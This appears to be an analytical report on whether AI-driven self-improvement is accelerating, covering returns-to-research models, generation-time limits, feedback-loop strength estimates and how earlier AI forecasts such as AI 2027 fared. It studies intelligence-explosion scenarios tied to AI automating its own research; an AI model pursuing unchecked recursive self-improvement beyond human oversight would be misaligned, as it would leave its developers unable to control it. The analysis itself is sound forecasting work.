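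OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents caused the break in Anthropic's trend, OpenAI's scores, which were already rising steeply, should have risen even faster in 2026. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's scores rose about 16.5 points a year, only a little faster than the industry's earlier average of 14. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its research process as a whole. Neither result supports the idea that agents were the main cause, but both companies are imperfect controls, because every large developer now uses agents and Google's full data are also private.

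Future data will help distinguish these explanations more clearly. If Anthropic is catching up, its progress should settle at about its competitors' pace during 2027. If it has been scaling up a neglected method, its progress should slow as that method takes up a large share of its compute. If agents are responsible, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as it uses them more, and other companies should speed up as well.

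Public records of discoveries make it possible to measure progress without an index. METR's *Notes* describe a study by Cunningham and Rush of how often people find new results in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. They also describe a study that sorted contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun into those made by humans and those made by agents. The speedrun is small, but anyone can see who made each improvement. An AI company could run a stronger test by giving a new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, a month before the rest. That would measure how much the model helps a team, but the company would still have to work out how much the teams' gains speed up the whole laboratory.

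## Would self-improvement keep accelerating once it began?

A company can double its pace of research once with agents' help and then stay at the new pace. In economists' models of AI research, a single number determines whether it would keep speeding up instead.

### Returns to research

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Let R be all the research effort spent on the software so far. The simplest model links the two with a power:

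S = R^r

The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times the software's quality S doubles for each doubling of the total effort R. At r = 2, doubling the effort doubles the quality twice. At r = 0.5, the effort has to double twice to double the quality once.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to S, so new effort arrives at the rate k × S, where k is a constant. To double S, the total effort R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from a total that is 2^(1/r) times as large, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort. But the software is now twice as good, so the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast. Compared with the doubling before it, each doubling therefore takes

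2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long. At r = 0.5, the next doubling needs four times the effort at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long. At r = 1 the two effects cancel. At r = 1.2, it needs only 1.78 times the effort and takes about 11% less time. If the first doubling takes three months, the totals are:

| Returns to research (r) | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
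|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 10 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed proportion less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. At r = 1.2 they take about 27 months in total, at which point the curve becomes vertical. The long-run outcome therefore depends sharply on whether r is above 1, but a small error in r near 1 changes the first few doublings very little.

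The model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work, which would be false if they duplicated each other's effort. On the other hand, it leaves out the possibility that the researchers get smarter as well as more numerous.

### Why steady growth says little about r

When research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort (both as logarithms). Suppose software improves threefold a year. If research effort also triples every year, r is 1. If effort grows ninefold, r is 0.5, and if it grows 1.7-fold, r is 2. In all three cases, software quality follows the same straight line on a logarithmic chart. The cases differ only once people and chips stop being added and AI has to sustain progress by itself. The line then bends downward at r = 0.5 and upward at r = 2.

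The history of computer chips is the standard warning against assuming that self-improvement would keep accelerating. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) points out that chip capacity kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014 because enormous increases in labor and capital made up for an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and argues that anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs strong evidence that AI is an exception.

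His example is a good argument against inferring self-improvement from a straight line, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings, and 43 years of doubling every two years is 21.5. Chip research therefore yielded about five doublings of capacity per doubling of effort, so r was about 5, even as ideas became much harder to find. An explosion depends on whether better technology adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find AI ideas are probably getting harder to find too. That counts against an explosion, but judging how much requires an estimate of r.

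The data for AI are rough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates of how fast algorithms have become more efficient, meaning how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen. On the input side, staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If salaries are a third of the cost and chips the rest, research effort grew about threefold a year. The efficiency estimates then imply these values of r:

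| Estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 |

The outcomes range from a loop that dies out to one that accelerates explosively within months. The first two rows also raise a problem for the whole method. If algorithms improve faster at larger scale, some of their past gains came from growing computing power. With hardware fixed, gains would be smaller, and r would be lower than the historical figure.

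Eth and Davidson take the same approach in their 2025 analysis for the research group Forethought. They estimate r from historical data on software efficiency and research inputs, and think it could exceed 1. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* judges from the evidence on diminishing returns that progress driven by software alone is more likely than not to accelerate after full automation. A range for r of 0.4 to 2.1 does not support a much stronger claim.

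Their analysis must also account for limited chips and how well more labor can make up for them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this substitution using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

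The philosopher Toby Ord questions the power-law model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In that model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord calls this singular growth and finds that it depends partly on the choice of a power law. If the percentage growth rate of a system's ability is instead proportional to the logarithm of that ability, growth speeds up forever and eventually overtakes every exponential, but ability stays finite on every date.

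In a simple case Ord gives, some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month. On his curve for this pattern, the measure would rise about 1,300-fold in the first year and three trillion-fold over two years. This growth is very fast, but the curve never becomes vertical.

A larger objection is that each round of the feedback loop takes time. A company has to find an improvement, train a model with it, and put that model to work before it gets the benefit in the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit in a year. However large the gain from each round becomes, it is still finite, so ability cannot become infinite by any finite date.

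Ord proves that singular growth, meaning growth without limit in a finite time, requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The gains must also add up without limit. Shrinking times alone are not enough, because generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to an infinite time, whereas generations of 2 years, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 4 years. The second sequence comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that each doubling of computer speed would double the speed of the digital researchers working on the next doubling.

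Very large gains in each round can't make up for the time per round shrinking too slowly. Falling doubling times can therefore mislead a forecaster. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the models are 2, 4 and 16 times better than their predecessors. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three, although each round still takes a year.

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. An agent might rewrite the instructions and tools around itself in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines would take decades.

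### What a fixed training time does

Suppose going from one model to the next takes six months of research and two months of training. Each model is twice as good as the last and does research twice as fast, so the research time shrinks to three months, then six weeks, and so on. Training always takes two months.

| Model | Research (months) | Training (months) | Total time so far | Total time if training were instant |
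|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 19.25 | 11.25 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 2 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2 | 32 | 12 |

If training were instant, infinitely many models would arrive by the end of the first year. If training takes two months, the generation time falls from eight months toward a floor of two. Progress accelerates for about two years, then settles into steady exponential growth of six doublings (64-fold) a year. If people alone can make software four times better in a year, or two doublings, the fully automated company makes as much progress each year as they would in three.

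The same delay also changes the earlier case of r = 1.2. Suppose the AI researchers start at the same speed as before but improve only once every three months, when a new model replaces the old one. After 27 months the software is about 780 times better. With continuous improvement, it would be nearly 30 billion times better by then and would reach infinity about two weeks later.

Training time need not stay fixed, because better software can train an equally good model faster. Eth and Davidson consider AI systems that use some of their gains this way. If training took 20% less time in every round, all the training times in the example would add up to ten months, and the curve would in theory become vertical again. But each model would improve less, because efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model better. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that training times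 could keep shrinking forever, and Ord expects them to reach a minimum.

He thinks the most likely trajectory has four phases. First, human research drives exponential growth. Automation then shortens the generation time, and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, ability levels off near some ceiling. He also warns that a tenfold speedup would produce a decade of human progress each year even if the shape of the curve did not change, which he thinks would bring many of the same dangers.

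### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ord's trajectory and the r equation both describe what happens when AI does the research. Naam instead looks at the loop as it runs now, and estimates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His evidence includes OpenAI's record on short research jobs, where agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He also argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

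Naam cites the model of Cunningham and colleagues for his chart of the loop's strength. It multiplies three quantities, which are easiest to follow as doublings:

loop strength = r × m × u

Here r is again the returns to research, m is the number of points a capabilities index gains when algorithms become twice as efficient, and u is the number of doublings of research effort that one more point brings. Doubling research effort gives r doublings of efficiency, which add r × m index points, which bring r × m × u further doublings of research effort. If this product is above 1, each round increases research effort by more than the last, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips.

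Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-improvement would keep accelerating only if each point gained on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by at least 15%, which would double it every five points. Their rough estimate of the actual gain, based on what engineers report since coding agents appeared, is 9%, which doubles productivity every eight points. By that estimate, the feedback loop would have to be about 1.6 times as strong as it is now. Naam's figure for this multiple is three to six times as high. With the same five-point threshold, it implies that productivity doubles only once every 25 to 50 points, or every two to three and a half years at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year.

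The threshold itself can't account for much of this difference. It depends on how many index points each doubling of research effort adds. If research inputs triple every year, they double 1.6 times a year. Even if research accounted for all 14 points and bigger training runs for none, each doubling would add about nine points instead of five. The disputed growth rate of algorithmic efficiency matters even less. A higher rate makes r larger, but it also spreads the same index gain over more doublings of efficiency, which makes m smaller.

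The uplift from AI matters far more. Three earlier estimates of it can go into the formula if agents gave researchers no help before February 2025, when Claude Code appeared, and the index has risen 14 points a year since. The last column allows for a fixed number of chips with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labor:

| Estimate of researcher uplift | Index points per doubling of productivity | Loop too weak by a factor of | The same, with chips fixed |
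|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff poll, March 2026) | 8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 (Kwa, Anthropic, mid-2026) | 14 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 1.7 (OpenAI survey on giving up headcount, autumn 2026) | 30 | 6 | 11 |

The staff poll comes close to the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. Naam's range matches the OpenAI survey, or Kwa's estimate with the limit on chips. So his conclusion depends mainly on how much agents help researchers, which randomized trials can no longer measure well. In a METR (2026) note, two of the model's creators also call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. But no row of the table reaches 1, so on these figures the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

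### Replies from those who expect an explosion

The table averages the uplift over a year or more, but the strength of the loop depends on what the latest improvement added. Anthropic's staff put their gain at 4 in March and about 12 in October, which is 1.6 doublings in seven months. The index would normally rise about eight points in that time, so the gain doubled about once every five points. Taken at face value, this means the loop had reached the threshold. But METR estimated nearly twice the normal pace for Anthropic's models, which would make it closer to ten points per doubling, and the October answers are weak evidence. Still, Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

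A more basic reply is that today's loop is the wrong one to measure, because people still limit its speed. Eth and Davidson consider the case where AI does all the research. A doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so m × u equals 1 and the strength of the loop is r. A loop five times too weak in 2026 could therefore be strong enough after full automation if r is above 1. Limited chips would raise this threshold to about 1.8 if labor's exponent is 0.55 and experiments need as much compute as before. Naam's estimate is therefore good evidence about whether an explosion has started, but weaker evidence about whether full automation would start one.

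Full automation could still come slowly, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI has excelled, where enormous persistence finds many easy gains that people never got to. Models went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Yet Patel (2026) concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. The comparison with mathematics also fits research with checkable answers better than it fits model design, where judging a new idea may take an expensive training run.

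That difference could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, the total computing power needed can then never fall by more than half. The loop could look self-sustaining during the first few improvements and then stall. Some processes also have a hard limit. For example, if code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can run at most twice as fast. The loop might also improve the skills needed to optimize algorithms much faster than the abilities the wider economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss all these ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but in their METR note two of them write that they don't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming.

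Measuring the loop more precisely would not settle this, because, as Ord shows, the condition for singular growth concerns the whole path. Stronger returns later can make up for weak returns over one stretch, and strong returns can fade. He therefore treats a measured strength above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that companies also report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning. These reports would show whether generation times were falling, and so whether one of his two conditions was on the way to being met.

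Forethought argues that AI could also improve chip designs, and eventually chip production, and that these loops might accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak. If the history of chip research is a guide, their returns could be well above 1. Better models also earn revenue that buys more chips, which creates another loop. But all of these loops have longer generation times than the software loop. A new chip design has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build, so even a strong hardware loop would be slow at first.

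## How have earlier extrapolations turned out?

Forecasters have been extending AI trends for years, and enough of the dates they predicted have passed to check the forecasts. Their accuracy has depended a good deal on what they were forecasting.

### Trend lines against expert judgment

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast how long the best 50% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours. Cotra explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and that continuing this trend would give just under 20 hours. She allowed for a possible speedup and guessed 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.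 Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

By November, METR found that the best models could finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. Here is how the forecasts compare, starting each of METR's January trend lines from five hours and running it for a year:

| Forecast for late 2026 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2019 | 18 hours |
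| Cotra in January | 24 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 35 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 85 hours |
| Cotra in February | over 100 hours |
| METR's finding in November | about 40 hours |

The trend since 2023 came very close to METR's November estimate. Cotra's January guess was also closer than her revision, so she had revised too far in response to one surprising model, whose estimate had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. But the three trend lines differ almost fivefold, and nobody could have known in January which would be most accurate. METR also added much longer tasks before making its November estimate, so the comparison is approximate.

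Larger groups of forecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 poll on how long the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars) and 3 among the public. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached about four hours in April. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's estimate from 2025. METR's newer estimate, based on the trend since 2023, would have given 5.4 hours.

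The median expert also expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Naam's conversion from index scores suggests that OpenAI's models could already do this on METR-style tasks in October 2026. On requests from OpenAI's researchers, he estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The panel's dates could therefore be years too late for the benchmark but too early for ordinary research work.

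Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected in six months took six to 18 months. In August 2025, Todd had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

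The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd thinks the solution is probably right, though he had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

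He gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. Second, he misread low scores. On a benchmark where scores grow exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is one doubling, just like going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees only a two-point gain will expect the next gain to be small too.

Extrapolations have also been too high. In the AI 2027 scenario, models reached 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Respondents to another survey expected 88% by the end of that year, but the actual figure was 81%. They did, however, underestimate AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

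The assessment of a forecast can also change within months. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* extended trends in computing power and efficiency to predict AI that could do a researcher's job by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rated the essay's revenue forecast of about $100 billion a year as well behind schedule, because the highest estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at an annual rate of $100 billion. The scorecard left the prediction about researchers open because nobody had demonstrated an AI doing research on its own from start to finish.

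### Schrittwieser's dates for 2026

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued for extrapolating from trends in AI progress in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared people who dismissed AI because of its current mistakes to people who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020, when case numbers were small but doubling steadily. He extended the trends in METR's time horizons and in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. He predicted that models would work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026.

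The eight-hour prediction came true early on METR's benchmark at 50% success, with Opus 4.6 in February. It was wrong at 80% success, where the best horizon METR measured that spring was about four hours. It was also wrong for the work OpenAI's researchers gave their agents. Even in October, those agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided.

Schrittwieser's prediction about experts came true on GDPval within three months. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professionals in about 71% of comparisons. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* cautions that high scores on such tests would not mean AI could do whole jobs. People would do less of the work by hand and delegate more of it to AI, as software engineers already do.

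The Remote Labor Index is harder. It gives agents multimedia projects that take people several days, and the top score was below 5% when Epoch AI compared the benchmarks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the best agent's work in November 2026 was judged at least as good as a professional's on 41.3% of projects. So whether a model had matched experts by late 2026 depends on whether the work takes hours or days.

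### How AI 2027 turned time horizons into a date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which published forecasting models with the story. One of the models converted METR's time horizons into a forecast date.

The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. It started from the best 80% horizon of early 2025, 15 minutes. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose one and a half months, and Eli Lifland chose ten years because he thought METR's tasks were much tidier than real work. The model extended the horizon until it reached the chosen length, added some months for the AI to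 become cheap, and shortened the total time because better AI would speed up research. It repeated this many times with randomly varied inputs.

The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve, with a doubling every 4.5 months, and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that faster curve, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1 months

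As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks toward zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. Before the adjustments for cost and faster research, the two curves give these dates, counting from April 2025:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (10 doublings) | January 2029 | September 2027 |
| 10 years (16 doublings) | May 2031 | May 2028 |
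| Infinite | never | January 2029 |

Lifland's requirement of ten years, meant to allow for the gap between benchmarks and real work, is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. It delays the predicted date by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by less than eight months on the faster curve.

### Was the bend in the data?

A computational physicist who examined the model's code in 2025 argued that its authors had assumed the faster curve rather than found it in the data. The curve becomes vertical after 45 months whatever the starting point. Even if AI could handle only nanosecond-long tasks in 2025, the curve would still put the arrival of superhuman coders before the end of 2029. The physicist also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the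 other a horizon of a few months.

The authors preferred a second model, which began with the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. They had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulations used the forecasters' own guesses for that date. The physicist also found that a widely shared chart of their forecast had not come from the model.

The forecasters paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the chart was unrepresentative and that they had chosen the faster curve somewhat arbitrarily, but they defended including that curve. They argued that leaving out everything without good data would also be a choice and could make a forecast worse. Even without built-in acceleration, they put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%.

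Their argument for acceleration was that longer tasks differ less from one another. For a person, moving from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than moving from one-day to two-day projects. Cotra has since given a fuller version. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a team can split a year-long software project into jobs of a few weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour jobs, some could manage others, and together they could work on projects of any length. She doubts this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

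The horizon has since grown faster than either forecast curve. It went from 15 minutes in February 2025 to about four hours in April 2026, which is four doublings in 14 months. The exponential curve would have taken 18 months and the faster curve about 15.5. This makes the near-term forecast look good, but it does not settle whether the doublings are speeding up, because a steady doubling every 3.5 months fits these two measurements perfectly. METR's new tasks had also raised the scores of the newest models.

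### A date that moved back and forth

AI 2027 described the year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work, but their median dates were later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was 2050 in early 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026.

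The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecast for an "Automated Coder" earlier. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now assumed that horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The required horizon is a judgment about what a horizon means in practice, and METR's chart could not show whether three years or one was right.

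FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original models, had expected a longer wait because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved toward its view during 2025 and back in early 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. A few months of releases have evidently been enough to shift a forecast by years.

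In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called time horizons a method with "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract one and assume the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

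An error in the starting value has a limited effect on this calculation. If current uplift is only 1.2, the date is one year later. The doubling time matters more, since raising it from five months to ten moves the date to early 2030. The main evidence for the doubling time is Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The calculation uses a considerably slower rate to correct for Mythos Preview's unusual jump and other researchers' doubts, but that rate still depends on people's estimates of their own productivity.

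### AI 2027's predictions for 2026

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario by comparing each quantity's actual change with the predicted change. The scenario predicted a 13-point gain on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual gain was 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted pace. In February 2026, the group put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave 75%, and their median was 84%. By August, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

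These averages combine quantities that behaved very differently. For 2026, the record so far is:

| Quantity | AI 2027 or its model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of the top company, September | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Valuation of the top company | $2.5 trillion | Anthropic hoped for $1.4 trillion |
| 80% time horizon at year's end | About three working weeks | Below one week, since METR put even the 50% horizon at about a week |
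| AI's speedup of software research at year's end | 1.9 times | Perhaps 1.7 times at Anthropic, from METR's October estimates |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |

Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted, and task length grew more slowly. The scenario's description of early 2026, in which companies automate much of their coding, matched events well. In August, the group that wrote it thought research speed was behind the scenario. METR's later estimate is much closer to the scenario, but it covers only one company and measures the growth of a capabilities index, while the scenario described the pace of improvement in algorithms.

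Naam instead compared the original scenario with what OpenAI's and Google's agents do on real tasks, and found that the scenario overestimated task length by more than a hundredfold. He acknowledges that the scenario's authors had expected a gap between METR's tasks and real work.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and a legitimate AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

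OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and judged the result. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that completes a few such tasks could meet it. "Under human direction" also allows a lot of help, and researchers often had to step in on the longer tasks. OpenAI's agents probably do meet its definition, but most people who hire an intern would expect them to finish a day's work without someone stepping in more than one time in three.

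Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that the same data showed agents rarely doing high-level planning. Reaching the intern goal on time is good evidence that OpenAI can forecast its own engineering a year ahead, but weaker evidence that it will reach the 2028 goal, which presumably requires much more of that planning. A company's target also differs from an outsider's forecast because the company can move people and chips toward meeting it, and Altman called these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research.

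### Moore's law and a doomsday that passed

Moore's law shows how long a trend can last when an industry works to maintain it. In 1965, the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year for a few years, and he predicted that this would continue until 1975. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, which roughly held for four decades. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around it. From the 1990s they published shared roadmaps that listed what the next generations of chips would need and which problems nobody could yet solve. Each company expected its rivals to keep to the schedule and paid what it took to keep up, even as the research effort required grew 18-fold.

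Even Moore's law held only for the number of transistors on a chip. Until the early 2000s, denser chips also ran at higher clock speeds. Then heat stopped clock speeds from rising much further, while the number of transistors continued to double. A forecast of single-processor speed based on Moore's law would have been badly wrong.

World population provides the opposite case. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the number of people alive over two millennia. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. The three researchers argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their growth equation:

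dN/dt = a × N^(1+k)

Here N is the population, a is a constant, and the best fit for k was about 1. At k = 1, the solution is

N = C ÷ (T − t)

where C is a constant, t is the year and T is the date at which the population becomes infinite. The population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The fit put T at Friday, November 13, 2026, and the paper stated that this would happen only if growth continued as before.

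| Year | Fitted curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

The curve passed every check for more than thirty years. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up paper in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The growth rate had already peaked in the late 1960s, but the population remained above the curve until the 1990s. The old data also left the doomsday date uncertain. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with k = 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 fits the same data reasonably well.

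Scott Alexander told this story in a 2019 essay, years before he co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In the population argument, more people produce more ideas, which support more people, just as better AI does more research, which produces better AI. The population loop failed because people began having fewer children as they grew richer and better educated.

It would have failed even if they hadn't. The growth rate on the fitted curve is 1 ÷ (T − t), which is 1.5% a year in 1960, almost 4% in 2000 and nearly 15% in 2020. Births could not have produced 15% growth a year, because a child takes well over a decade to become a parent, however many people there are. In Ord's terms, the generation time could not shrink. Moore's law required only a steady rate, a doubling about every two years, and companies could sustain that with more money and researchers.

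The AI Futures Project's model had a similar omission until August 2026. It left out the time needed to retrain an AI model with better algorithms before they could take effect. When the group added training time, the forecast takeoff became somewhat slower.
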